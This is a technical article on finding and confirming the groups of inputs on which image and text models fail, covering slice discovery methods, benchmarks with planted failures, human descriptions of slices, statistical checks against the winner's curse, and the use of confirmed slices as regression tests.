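False discovery rates on the synthetic images were between 2% and 9%. They would probably be higher on a real model, because the test models made hardly any errors outside their planted failure groups, which left little else for a method to mistake for a pattern. The calculation also left out the models on which a method discovered nothing. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate the rate for COCO because the models there might also have failure groups that nobody planted.

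### What makes a group hard to find

As the number of failure groups in a synthetic model rose from one to three, all four methods found a smaller share of the groups, and a larger share of their slices were false discoveries. According to Plumb and colleagues, earlier benchmarks, including Domino's, mostly used models with a single planted group, so their scores may overstate how well the methods work on real models. Missing one of several groups can also undermine repairs. Plumb and colleagues cite later work in which repairing one failure often made another worse.

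Narrow groups were harder to find for every method except Spotlight. They are also smaller. If each feature has two equally likely values, a group with five fixed values contains about 3% of the images, and one with seven contains less than 1%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a narrow definition from the effect of small size.

These two effects were hard to separate on photographs because narrow groups were harder to plant in models that had several groups. Narrow groups made up 54% of the successfully planted groups in models with one group and 40% in models with three, so any difference between these models could have come from the number of groups or how narrow they were. Plumb and colleagues therefore trained further models in which only one of these factors varied, and both effects generally remained.

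Recovery also depends on which features define the group. All the methods had trouble with groups defined partly by whether the square was above or below the middle of the image. Image networks are often built to recognise an object wherever it appears, so an embedding may contain little information about position. This could be a problem for a pedestrian detector that fails mainly near the edge of the frame. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the embedding of the model under test, were less sensitive to the choice of features than Domino and Barlow, which use an external embedding.

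### When two groups end up in one slice

Plumb and colleagues also looked at which slices contained the images from undiscovered groups. In a merged slice, at least 80% of the images come from planted groups, but no single group supplies 80%. An impure slice has too many images from outside the planted groups.

| Method | In a slice that belonged to the group | In a merged slice | In an impure slice | In no slice |
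|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 57% | 42% | 0% |
| Spotlight | 46% | 33% | 4% | 13% |
| Domino | 38% | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| Barlow | 15% | 39% | 44% | 2% |

When PlaneSpot missed a group, none of the group's images were in a slice pure enough to count. Spotlight had often found almost half of the images in a group it missed, but this coverage was too low for the group to count as recovered.

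Merging failure groups may do less harm in practice than it does to the scores. Suppose the pedestrian detector also fails on people carrying umbrellas, and a slice holds 60 people who are partly hidden at night and 40 with umbrellas. Its purity is 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other, so it matches neither. If no other slice covers these people, the method is scored as missing both groups, and the slice counts as a false discovery even though everyone in it belongs to a failure group. A person looking through the slice could easily spot both themes, but they might instead notice the darkness, write "partly hidden at night" and miss the umbrellas. Clustering the slice again is an easy precaution that could split the groups, since those that PlaneSpot merged were usually well separated on its map.

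Failures can sometimes be divided correctly in more than one way. Suppose a detector fails on everyone who is partly hidden or outdoors at night. The groups "everyone at night" and "partly hidden by day" describe the failures completely, and so do "everyone partly hidden" and "fully visible at night". If all the combinations are equally common and the benchmark has labelled the first pair, a method that returns the second pair gets a discovery rate of 0, although its description is just as good. SpotCheck excludes such cases by requiring any two planted groups to differ in at least two of the features they share. The failures of real models may not meet this requirement, so a tester should compare the combined contents of the slices before treating two different lists as a disagreement.

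### The 2026 retest

*CB-SLICE* compared its method with several older ones on four datasets, each with two known failure groups. In Waterbirds, the groups were waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The other datasets were celebrity portraits, photographs of cats and dogs in which cats are usually indoors and dogs outdoors, and the pairs of handwritten digits described earlier. The older methods ran on both an ordinary network and concept bottleneck models, but CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models. Each cell gives precision-at-10 followed by purity.

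| Method and model | Waterbirds | Portraits | Cats and dogs | Digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, ordinary network | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.14 |
| GEORGE, ordinary network | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 0.23 |
| HiBug2, ordinary network | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Spotlight, ordinary network | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
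| Domino, bottleneck model | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.02 |
| CB-SLICE, bottleneck model | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

The bottleneck rows are for models whose two parts were trained together.

Domino's Waterbirds result shows how much the two measures can differ. On average, about five of a matched slice's ten strongest members belonged to the known group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. Someone who looked at the top ten would have a fair chance of guessing the theme, but a test class made from the whole slice would mostly contain other birds. If 5% of a slice were waterbirds on land and the rest were typical images, the network's error rate on it would be about 3%, compared with 2.3% overall and 25% on waterbirds on land.

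The low purity is probably due largely to the number of slices. *CB-SLICE* chose this number for Domino by silhouette score, which gave four for Waterbirds. The validation set has 3,696 images, an average of 924 per slice, and only 44 of them show waterbirds on land. Even a slice of average size that contained all 44 would be only about 5% pure. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit 25 slices in their own experiments and keep those with the most errors, so smaller slices might have given Domino a better score.

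CB-SLICE also appears to have had an easier task, because it clusters only the failures, while the older methods apparently received the correct predictions too. For example, *CB-SLICE* mentions all samples when it describes the HiBug2 search.

Drawing only from a model's errors greatly raises the purity expected by chance. For the two Waterbirds groups, average purity would be about 0.03 for images drawn at random from the validation set and about 0.24 for images drawn at random from the jointly trained bottleneck model's errors. Domino's score on that model is also 0.24. CB-SLICE's purity of 0.76 is about three times that chance level, so the method clearly finds structure. But a fair comparison would remove the correct predictions from the older methods' slices before calculating purity, or give every method only the errors.

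CB-SLICE's two scores are similar because its slices are small. The bottleneck model made about 95 errors on the Waterbirds validation set, and CB-SLICE divided them into ten slices. The average slice therefore has fewer than ten images, so the ten strongest members are often nearly the whole slice.

*CB-SLICE* doesn't report coverage, and argues that several small, uniform slices can be more useful than one broad slice. That is reasonable for diagnosing faults. But the bottleneck model failed on only 36% of waterbirds on land and 19% of landbirds on water, so slices made only of failures can't cover more than those shares of the two groups. At SpotCheck's thresholds, the method would discover neither group unless the tester also applied its slicing functions to the images the model classified correctly.

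HiBug2's two scores are similar for a different reason. Its slices are filters that either include an image or exclude it, so there is no obvious way to choose the ten strongest members. The retest also changed the method by replacing a helper model's predictions with correct attribute labels, which should have helped. But it searched all classes together, so a filter couldn't specify "waterbird" directly, even though both Waterbirds groups depend on the class.

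Averaging over two groups can also hide the fact that a method missed one of them completely. HiBug2 scored 0.55 on the digit pairs. A method would get the same score if it isolated the pairs of twos perfectly but returned all the pairs of ones, only 10% of which belong to the failure group.

The portraits are a weak test for the ordinary network. It classified 95.6% of blond men correctly, compared with 98.9% of other men, so this group wouldn't have met the ten-point requirement in the Domino study. The second group is unclear because *CB-SLICE* describes it as women with heavy make-up but reports women's accuracy by whether they wore lipstick. The network did better on women who wore lipstick.

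### Why the rankings change

Spotlight discovered 79% of the groups on SpotCheck's synthetic images but had almost no success in a 2026 evaluation. Nearly all the errors in SpotCheck were in planted groups, so a region with high losses was very likely to be one of them. The ordinary Waterbirds network made about 84 errors on the validation set, and fewer than half came from the two known groups. A search for high losses could easily return the other errors instead, such as the 30 or so misclassified waterbirds on water. SpotCheck also restricted the search to one class, which kept false alarms out of the slices.

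Domino's ranking depends partly on its embedding, since CLIP suits photographs better than computer-drawn shapes. When Plumb and colleagues used the model's own embedding instead, Domino did as well as Spotlight on the synthetic images. The ranking also depends on the mix of groups in the benchmark. On COCO, Domino did better than PlaneSpot on models with a single broad group, while PlaneSpot did better on models with several.

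The architecture of the model under test can change the scores. When *CB-SLICE* used a different network inside a bottleneck model whose parts were trained one after the other, Domino's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while CB-SLICE's score hardly changed.

Another reason for caution is that researchers have an interest in their own methods doing well. Domino, PlaneSpot and CB-SLICE each did best overall in the study that introduced it, and each method's inventors also chose or built the test. The same is true of *GH-ESD*, in which the new method outperformed HiBug2.

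The evidence for InfEmbed is stronger in this respect, because Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks built by other researchers, SpotCheck and DCBench. But SpotCheck may suit InfEmbed unusually well. The planted failures all come from mislabelled training images, and InfEmbed groups test inputs by the training examples that affected them. Errors in the same planted group probably come from the same wrong labels, which would make them easy to cluster. Failures caused by missing training data have no such set of examples to group them by.

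Results on models with similar data and similar suspected failures are therefore more useful for choosing a method than the ranking in any one table. If a tester suspects a spurious correlation, for example, the model's own embedding and the confusion matrix are sensible places to start. For rare subclasses in photographs, the evidence favours an external embedding.

### Planted and natural failures

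Planted failures are useful only if they resemble those in real models. Plumb and colleagues call this an open question, and their attempts to plant failures in other ways suggest that the resemblance is limited. They tried several methods on 50 synthetic configurations:

| Change to the training data | Models that learned all the intended failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels on all images in the group | 50 of 50 |
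| Wrong labels on half of them | 36 of 50 |
| Wrong labels on 30% of them | 5 of 50 |
| No images from the group | 0 of 50 |

The last row is surprising, because missing data is a common explanation for failures in real systems. These images are probably simple enough that a model that has learned to recognise squares can handle an unfamiliar combination of colour and texture. With real photographs, a model may never have learned the features it needs.

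Models also rarely give the wrong answer on nearly a whole group. The invented pedestrian detector still finds 70% of the people who are partly hidden at night, so most members of its failure group are successes. A planted group with almost 100% errors is much easier for a search method to separate from the rest.

Planting failure groups with wrong labels may also favour the model's own embedding. A network that learns to label striped squares with text differently from other squares has to represent that combination, but it doesn't have to separate a rare subclass that it never learned. This would help explain why PlaneSpot and Spotlight did well on synthetic images, while the model's own embedding did poorly on rare subclasses in the Domino study.

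Real failures can also be scattered or lack a clear boundary in the embedding space. Plumb and colleagues made two-dimensional maps for models trained in the usual way and looked for failures that earlier researchers had reported. Many were visible, including blond men in the celebrity portraits. But frisbees without dogs or people appeared as scattered outliers, which a method that looks for dense clusters would probably miss. Baseball gloves away from a baseball field had no clear boundary, because the model's confidence fell gradually across the map and was also low for some nearby images taken on a field. The reported failure on tiger cats not shown in close-up didn't appear on the map.

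Even on COCO, the researchers can't be sure which failure group they planted. If a model does badly on elephants with people, the cause may be a narrower group, such as elephants with riders, that the dataset's labels don't identify. A method that returns only the images with riders would then score low on coverage, although it had found the real problem.

### Choosing settings without known groups

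Plumb and colleagues tuned each method for the synthetic tests on similar models whose planted groups they knew, so the synthetic scores reflect favourable settings. They could not tune the methods for each COCO model and suspect that the settings they used were not the best. Poor settings may therefore explain part of the drop in scores on photographs, especially for Spotlight, which is very sensitive to its minimum size setting.

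A tester with a real model is in the same position. The silhouette score can be used to choose the number of slices without labels, but it measures only how well clusters separate and does not take the model's errors into account. On Waterbirds, the broadest differences between images are probably the type of bird and the background, so a few large clusters that hide the failures can still get a good silhouette score. *CB-SLICE* instead chose the settings for its own method by how accurately slice membership predicted an input's true and predicted concepts. This criterion is closer to what a failure slice should capture, so the new method had a better selection rule as well as a different algorithm.

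A tester could also adapt the Domino study's use of simulated predictions to choose search settings without retraining the model. The tester would pick an attribute that the data already records, such as red clothing, and change some of the recorded detections of people in red to misses. The search should then return a slice of people in red. The tester can repeat this with several attributes and group sizes to see which settings recover the artificial groups, then use those settings on the real results.

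This check works best for methods that use an external embedding, because editing the recorded results doesn't change how the model under test represents an image. The artificial errors would also be spread evenly through the group, which real errors may not be. Still, if a method can't find 100 people in red after the tester has turned a third of their detections into misses, its failure to find other groups in the same data is little evidence that there are none.

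## Naming a slice and checking the description on new data

A discovered slice is a list of inputs, and a tester can't do much with it until someone describes what the inputs have in common. That description usually fits many more inputs than the slice contains. Suppose a method returns 50 people from the pedestrian detector's results, 35 of whom the detector missed. A tester sees that all 50 are partly hidden at night and describes the slice that way.

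| Group | Pedestrians | Misses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered slice | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Others who fit the description | 250 | 55 | 22% |
| Everyone who fits the description | 300 | 90 | 30% |

The slice's error rate is far higher than that of the whole group that fits the description, because the method selects for misses. It could even return a convincing slice from a group with no weakness. If the detector missed only 5% of the 300, a slice of 20 people that included all 15 misses would have an error rate of 75%.

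The description is therefore a hypothesis until the tester measures the error rate on inputs that the method did not select. The other 250 pedestrians cannot replace new data because the method has already removed many of the misses from this group, which makes their 22% error rate too low.

### How often people's descriptions are right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked people to describe slices and then checked the descriptions. They trained a small image network on the COCO photographs without planting any failures. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the network's misses, for a total of 60 slices.

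The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each described 12 slices, giving 180 descriptions in total, three for each slice. For each slice, a participant saw the top 20 images with the misses marked, wrote one description and selected the images that fitted it. Participants did not know which method had produced a slice.

To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank images of the same object by how well they matched the text. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted the description. They counted a description as correct if the network's detection rate on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the object. They checked 136 descriptions this way and dropped the rest because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

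| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions | Standard error (percentage points) | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Random misses | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. Participants found slices from both methods easier to describe than random misses, and PlaneSpot's slices seemed as coherent as Domino's. But about half the descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

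Across the two methods, Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between the number of images that fitted a description and whether the description was correct (the rank correlation was 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. We would expect this if the methods often pick out the failures within a group that the network otherwise handles well. A description therefore still needs checking on new data, even when most of the images fit it.

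People also described the same slices differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 discovered slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. It makes sense to have several people describe a slice independently and to check each distinct description.

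Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which allowed only one group per description. In a pilot study without this rule, people often described two groups joined by "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with another striped animal.

Several participants wanted to look up other images to test their descriptions. *VISLIX* (2025), an interface for examining slices, offers something similar by letting an expert type a text query to create a hypothetical slice. This is a good way to refine a description before the final check.

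### Why the choice of matching images matters

The study covers only one network and five objects. Specialists such as radiologists might describe slices from their own field better than the students did. Three people described each slice, so the answers are not independent and the standard errors are probably too small. The approximate checking is a more serious limitation.

CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared the images that fitted a description with those 100 images, so that both samples would have the same bias. This may overcorrect, because a description would count as correct if the network detected broccoli in 65% of the images that fitted it, even though that is higher than the 58% for all broccoli images.

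They therefore tried two other versions of the check. Both compared the matching images with all images of the object, but the second ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name alone.

| Check | All descriptions | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Compared with all images of the object | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
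| New ranking, compared with all images | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

Domino did best every time, but the share of correct descriptions depended heavily on the method of checking. In a small test with five descriptions, 75% of the images from the new ranking matched their descriptions, compared with 48% from the original ranking. But the network was right on only 30% of the matching images from the new ranking, compared with 47% of those from the original. A person had confirmed that these images matched, so the difference came from which matching images each ranking selected. A random sample would avoid this.

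The images also came from the test data the methods had searched, so some of the failures that produced a slice may have helped confirm its description. Domino may have had an extra advantage because it clusters CLIP embeddings and the check used CLIP to find matches.

### The worst of many groups

Even if a method returned every member of each group, the worst groups would still look worse than they are. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments with several treatments, describes it as the tendency to overestimate effects that were selected for being large.

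Suppose a model makes errors at random on 5% of inputs. The probability that a group of 40 has at least six errors is

$$P(X\ge6)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{40}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{40-k}\approx0.014 .$$

Six errors in 40 is a rate of 15%, three times the average. A tester who had chosen this one group in advance would have good reason to suspect a real weakness. But among 200 such groups, an average of about 2.8 will have six or more errors by chance. If the groups don't overlap, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. On 40 new inputs from a group that had six errors only by chance, the model would make two errors on average.

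Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, observed a similar drop in a language model's results. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions about long documents and split the questions into two halves. In the first half, they compared error rates for 34 properties of the questions, and a high density of entity phrases, such as names, stood out. The model's error rate was 36 percentage points lower on questions with this property than on the others, but in the second half it was only five points lower.

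On its own, the first result would have looked significant, with a p-value of 0.008. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the property has no connection with the errors.) Correcting for 34 properties raised the p-value to 0.28. The five-point difference doesn't prove that the property is irrelevant, because a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

A strong pattern still appears when checked on new data. In another of their tests, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. Its error rate was 67 percentage points higher when the search took three lookups instead of one, and the difference was still 48 points on the held-out questions.

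When new data is hard to get, researchers may be able to correct the original estimate for how the group was chosen. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) does this for clinical trials. The correction removes most of the winner's curse, but the remaining error can be about as large as the standard error. The result also applies only to the subgroup that the search found, which may differ from the true subgroup. If a model can be run on more labelled inputs, testing the group on a new sample is simpler.

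### From description to confirmed slice

Before the search starts, the tester should set aside a confirmation set of labelled data that plays no part in finding or describing the slices. Related inputs need to stay in the same set, because two frames from the same drive may show the same pedestrian a moment apart. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does this by splitting its data by prompt. One language model proposes differences between two models' answers to some of the prompts, and another tests the proposals on the rest.

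The description has to be clear enough for someone else to apply. Johnson and colleagues told participants to avoid phrases like "small tennis rackets" because "small" has no clear cutoff. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers later wrote a rule requiring a visible person and food either held by that person or in the giraffe's mouth. "Partly hidden at night" would need similar limits, such as requiring that at least a quarter of the body is covered and the street lights are on.

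The tester should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter and which statistical test to use. Before testing, *EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing model failures, records these choices in what it calls a contract. The contract also states the claim, the rule for which inputs it covers, the expected direction of the effect and the quality of evidence required.

Next, the tester collects every input in the confirmation set that fits the description, or a random sample of them. To get a random sample, the tester can go through the set in random order and stop after a fixed number of inputs. The person judging whether an input fits shouldn't know whether the model got it right. If 3% of pedestrians are partly hidden at night, finding 100 of them takes about 3,300 judgements.

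The error rate on the matches then needs an interval. With $n$ matches and an observed error rate $\hat p$, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. If the detector misses 28 of 100 matching pedestrians, the interval runs from 20% to 37%, far above the 4.2% for everyone else. If it misses 5 of 20, the interval runs from 11% to 47%. That would still indicate a weakness, but the gap could be smaller than ten percentage points.

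A tester who checks several descriptions needs a stricter threshold for each, because every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 200 groups, each p-value has to be below 0.00025, so a group of 40 would need at least nine errors instead of six (again assuming a 5% base rate). But if the tester uses the search data only to pick ten descriptions and then checks these on the confirmation set, the correction covers only ten tests, and seven errors are enough. A group with a true error rate of 15% would reach seven errors 39% of the time, but nine only 14% of the time.

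The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the average share of false findings among the accepted ones, instead of the chance of any false finding at all. The tester sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{q\,r}{L},$$

and accepts the first $r$ descriptions. Here $q$ is the permitted share of false findings. Suppose five descriptions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. With $q=0.05$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the tester accepts the first three. Bonferroni's limit of 0.01 would leave only the first.

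Repantis and colleagues instead compared each property with "decoys", which they made by randomly shuffling which questions had the property. They measured the difference in error rates after each of many shuffles to see how large a difference chance can produce. They kept the properties that stood out from the decoys, and confirmed one only if the difference on held-out questions had the same direction and was at least ten points.

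In simulations based on the long-document questions but with no real pattern, the decoy method confirmed at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time with 100 decoys and about 4% of the time with 1,000. Benjamini–Hochberg, with the same check on held-out questions, did so 1.4% of the time. It therefore seems the better default, and it needs no decoys.

Small confirmation sets also miss real failures. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with 55 to 80 questions in each half and one real difference. When the difference was 15 points, the decoy method confirmed it less than 10% of the time. The rate reached about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit. An unconfirmed description may therefore be right, and the interval is more informative than "not confirmed".

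They also give a formula for planning the size of the held-out set. If the rest of the data is large, it reduces to

$$m\approx\frac{z^2\,p_1(1-p_1)}{(\delta-c)^2} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of matching inputs needed, $p_1$ is their true error rate, $\delta$ is the true gap between their error rate and that of the rest, and $c$ is the smallest observed gap needed to pass. For an 80% chance of passing, $z$ is 0.84. If the true error rates are 20% for matching inputs and 5% for the rest, and the observed gap must be at least ten percentage points, the tester needs about 45 matches. If the true gap is exactly ten points, the description will pass only about half the time, however much data there is.

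If a description fails and the tester rewrites it after looking at the errors, the new version needs to be checked on new data, because the confirmation set was used to write it.

### Collecting matches with a language model

Reading thousands of inputs to find a hundred matches takes a lot of work, and a keyword search misses too many of them. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location. A longer list of search terms found 65%, but researchers had to read 30% of the relevant reviews to write it.

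Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, introduced SemSlicer, which uses a language model to find the texts in a dataset that match a user's word or phrase, such as "Muslim". The program turns the phrase into a yes-or-no question, "Is the text related to Muslim?", which a language model or the user can refine. It can also pick eight varied texts from the dataset and have GPT-4 Turbo label them as examples. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every text. Unlike a slice discovery method, SemSlicer doesn't use the errors of the model under test.

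Yang and colleagues tested nine versions of the program on 26 slices that already had labels. They used the F1 score, which combines purity $P$ and coverage $C$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PC}{P+C} .$$

The best version, which used examples and a question edited by a person, averaged 75.9%. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and a simple question without examples averaged 63.0%. Scores varied widely between slices. The best version scored 95.8% on hotel reviews that mention the price, but only 10.9% on online comments about men. Some of the low scores reflect errors in the human labels. When the researchers looked at 40 supposedly wrong matches from four difficult slices, they thought that 24 did belong.

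The automatic version cost about $1.70 per slice for 6,000 comments and took about 15 minutes. Yang and colleagues estimated that paying people to do the same work would cost $432. These figures are from 2024, so a current model may well be more accurate.

They then checked whether these imperfect matches were good enough to find weak slices. For each slice, they used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts, to compare the accuracy of the model under test on the slice with its accuracy on the whole dataset. With the correct labels, seven of the 26 slices were significantly weak. The automatic version found all seven but also wrongly flagged the slice of hate-speech examples about gay people. The model was 70.6% accurate on the true slice but 63.8% on the texts the program had collected for it.

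Wrong matches generally make a real gap look smaller, and a tester can partly correct for this as described earlier for attribute labels. But as the false alarm shows, wrong matches can also create a gap where none exists. Zhang and colleagues note in *GH-ESD* that a group's high error rate may come from poor grouping or from false matches by the helper model. A person should therefore check some of the collected texts and some of the rejected ones without seeing the tested model's results.

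Looking at the matches can also reveal a problem with the description. One researcher who tried the program wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, but asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "he" and "she". The tester can safely rewrite a description at this point, as long as they haven't yet seen which matches the model got wrong.

### Whether the named attribute explains the errors

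A confirmed description identifies where a model fails, but it may not name the reason. Suppose many of the pedestrians who are partly hidden at night are also far from the camera, and the results look like this:

| | Partly hidden at night | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Far away | 80 of 200 missed (40%) | 304 of 800 missed (38%) |
| Nearby | 10 of 100 missed (10%) | 106 of 8,900 missed (1.2%) |
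| All | 90 of 300 missed (30%) | 410 of 9,700 missed (4.2%) |

The overall gap is about 26 percentage points. But if the comparison group also had two far-away people for every nearby one, its error rate would be about 26%, only four points below the night group's. Distance would therefore account for most of the gap, and collecting more night images of people close to the camera would do little to close it.

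With many attributes, a table like this has too many nearly empty cells. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, instead compare each input with its closest counterpart in the other group. They tested a segmentation model on data from a driving simulator, which recorded each pedestrian's attributes automatically. The model's score for a pedestrian was the overlap between the predicted and true areas, from 0 to 1.

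The simulator drew its pedestrians from a set of numbered 3D figures, and the model did worse on figures 9 and 23 than on the others. To find out whether the figures themselves were the reason, the researchers took each pedestrian from the smaller of two groups and found the most similar one in the larger group. They compared distance from the car, the visible share of the body, number of pixels, size of the surrounding box and horizontal position. They rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1 and discarded pairs more than 0.2 apart. The matched difference is the average over the remaining pairs $M$:

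$$\Delta_{\text{matched}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M}\big(P(x)-P(y)\big),$$

where $P$ is the model's score. The table shows by how much the model did worse on the two weak figures than on the four strongest.

| Compared with | Figure 9, all | Figure 9, matched | Figure 23, all | Figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Figure 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
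| Figure 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Figure 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

For figure 9, most of the gap disappeared, so its pedestrians were probably just in harder situations. For figure 23, the gap grew slightly, which suggests that something about the figure itself is hard for the model. Figure 9 already had plenty of training images, but figure 23 had only about half as many as figure 26, so more images of figure 23 might help.

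The unmatched inputs can point to the real cause. When Gannamaneni and colleagues matched figure 9 with the smaller group for figure 8, the model's average score was 0.51 on the matched figure 9 pedestrians and 0.39 on the unmatched ones. A tester could look for another attribute that the unmatched pedestrians share.

Matching can only rule out recorded attributes. If figure 23 always wears dark clothes, the clothes may be the problem, and these data couldn't separate their effect from that of the figure itself. The researchers also left out pedestrians that the model missed completely, which are the most serious failures. They don't give intervals for the matched differences, although the large gaps for figure 23 are consistent across all four comparisons.

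A more direct test is to change one attribute and run the model again. In a simulator, a tester can put a different figure in the same scene. For photographs, the tester would need an image generator to make the change, which is less reliable. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that the results of a representative prompt-based editing method depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and often didn't properly reflect the requested change. If the detector misses a pedestrian after such an edit, someone has to check that the edit made the requested change and no others.

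## Using confirmed slices as regression classes in safety testing

In regression testing, programmers rerun old tests after each change to a program to check that what used to work still does. A confirmed slice can serve as one of these tests for a neural network. Retraining can alter every parameter in the network, so a weakness that developers repaired in one version may return in the next.

A regression class is a fixed, reproducible group of test inputs on which the tester measures every new version of the model. To turn a confirmed slice into one, the tester needs a membership rule that doesn't change with the model, enough inputs for a useful result, and a pass criterion written down before the test. The class must also include inputs that the model gets right.

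A regression class should include the slice's successes as well as its failures. Suppose the invented detector missed 90 of 300 people at night, and a retrained version also misses 90, only 60 of whom are the same people. The error rate on all 300 is 30% both times. On the 90 old misses alone, it falls from 100% to 67%, which looks like a big improvement because that test leaves out the 30 new misses among the 210 people whom the first version found.

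### Choosing a membership rule

A cluster in the tested model's own embedding is a poor membership rule because the embedding changes when developers retrain the model. Let $x$ be the embedding in the second-to-last layer and $W$ the weights of the last layer, so that the model's output is $Wx$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(WA^{-1})(Ax)=Wx .$$

Two versions can therefore give identical outputs from different embeddings. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, and the rule includes everyone within distance 1 of (3, 0). If the next version swaps the coordinates, the people partly hidden at night move to around (0, 3), and the rule now includes whoever used to be around (0, 3) instead. Real retraining doesn't produce such a neat swap, and the embedding may move less if training starts from the previous version's weights, but ordinary training does nothing to keep it in place.

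Running the clustering again on each version doesn't show how well a repair worked, because the search looks for whatever the new version gets wrong. Suppose a repair cuts the misses in a night group of 300 people from 90 to 30, so the error rate falls from 30% to 10%. The search before the repair returned 50 people, 35 of whom the detector missed, and the search after it returns 40 people, with 24 misses. A tester who compared only these two slices would see the error rate fall from 70% to 60% and conclude that the repair had barely worked.

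GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot normally use the tested model's embedding, so their slices need a new rule before they can serve as tests. One easy solution is to keep a copy of the model version in which the slice appeared and use it only to compute embeddings, like any other frozen network. The table compares five possible rules.

| Membership rule | What the tester has to keep | New members? | Main weakness |
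|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The inputs and their labels | No | Developers gradually fit the model to the list |
| Frozen external embedding | The network, the preprocessing and the boundary of the region | Yes | Members may have no common description |
| Attribute rule | Written definitions of the attributes | Yes | Someone has to label every new input |
| Text description judged by a model | The wording, the judging model and the threshold | Yes | A new judge changes the class |
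| Simulator settings | The simulator version, settings and random seeds | Yes, without limit | The images may differ from real ones |

A fixed list gives the cleanest comparison between versions because every version is tested on the same inputs. A tester can use a frozen embedding to add new inputs to a slice, but only if they save everything that affects the result, including how the program crops and compresses images. If the embedding comes from an online service, the provider may change or withdraw it.

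Attribute rules are the easiest to explain to a safety team, especially when written in the terms of the operational design domain, as in the pipeline from Gannamaneni and colleagues. Labelling a large dataset by hand often costs too much, but a regression class needs only a few hundred members, so testers can check all of them. A helper model can suggest candidates, but testers should also check some of the inputs it rejected. Otherwise the class will contain only people the helper model recognises easily, and the detector may detect them easily too.

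A text description lets a helper model choose the members of a regression class, but the class then depends on that model. Suppose the helper model accepts 90% of the 300 people who are partly hidden at night and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 9,700. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the class has 367 members and an error rate of about 23%. If an updated helper model wrongly accepts 3% of the others, the class grows to 561 members and its error rate drops to about 17%, although the detector hasn't changed.

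With a simulator, the tester knows exactly what each image contains and can produce as many as the test needs, but nobody can specify every detail that might affect a network. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, observe that a description of a traffic scene has to be much coarser than individual pixels. They suggest recording in varied real conditions so that the data includes details nobody specified. A simulated class is therefore useful alongside real images, but using it in place of them is risky.

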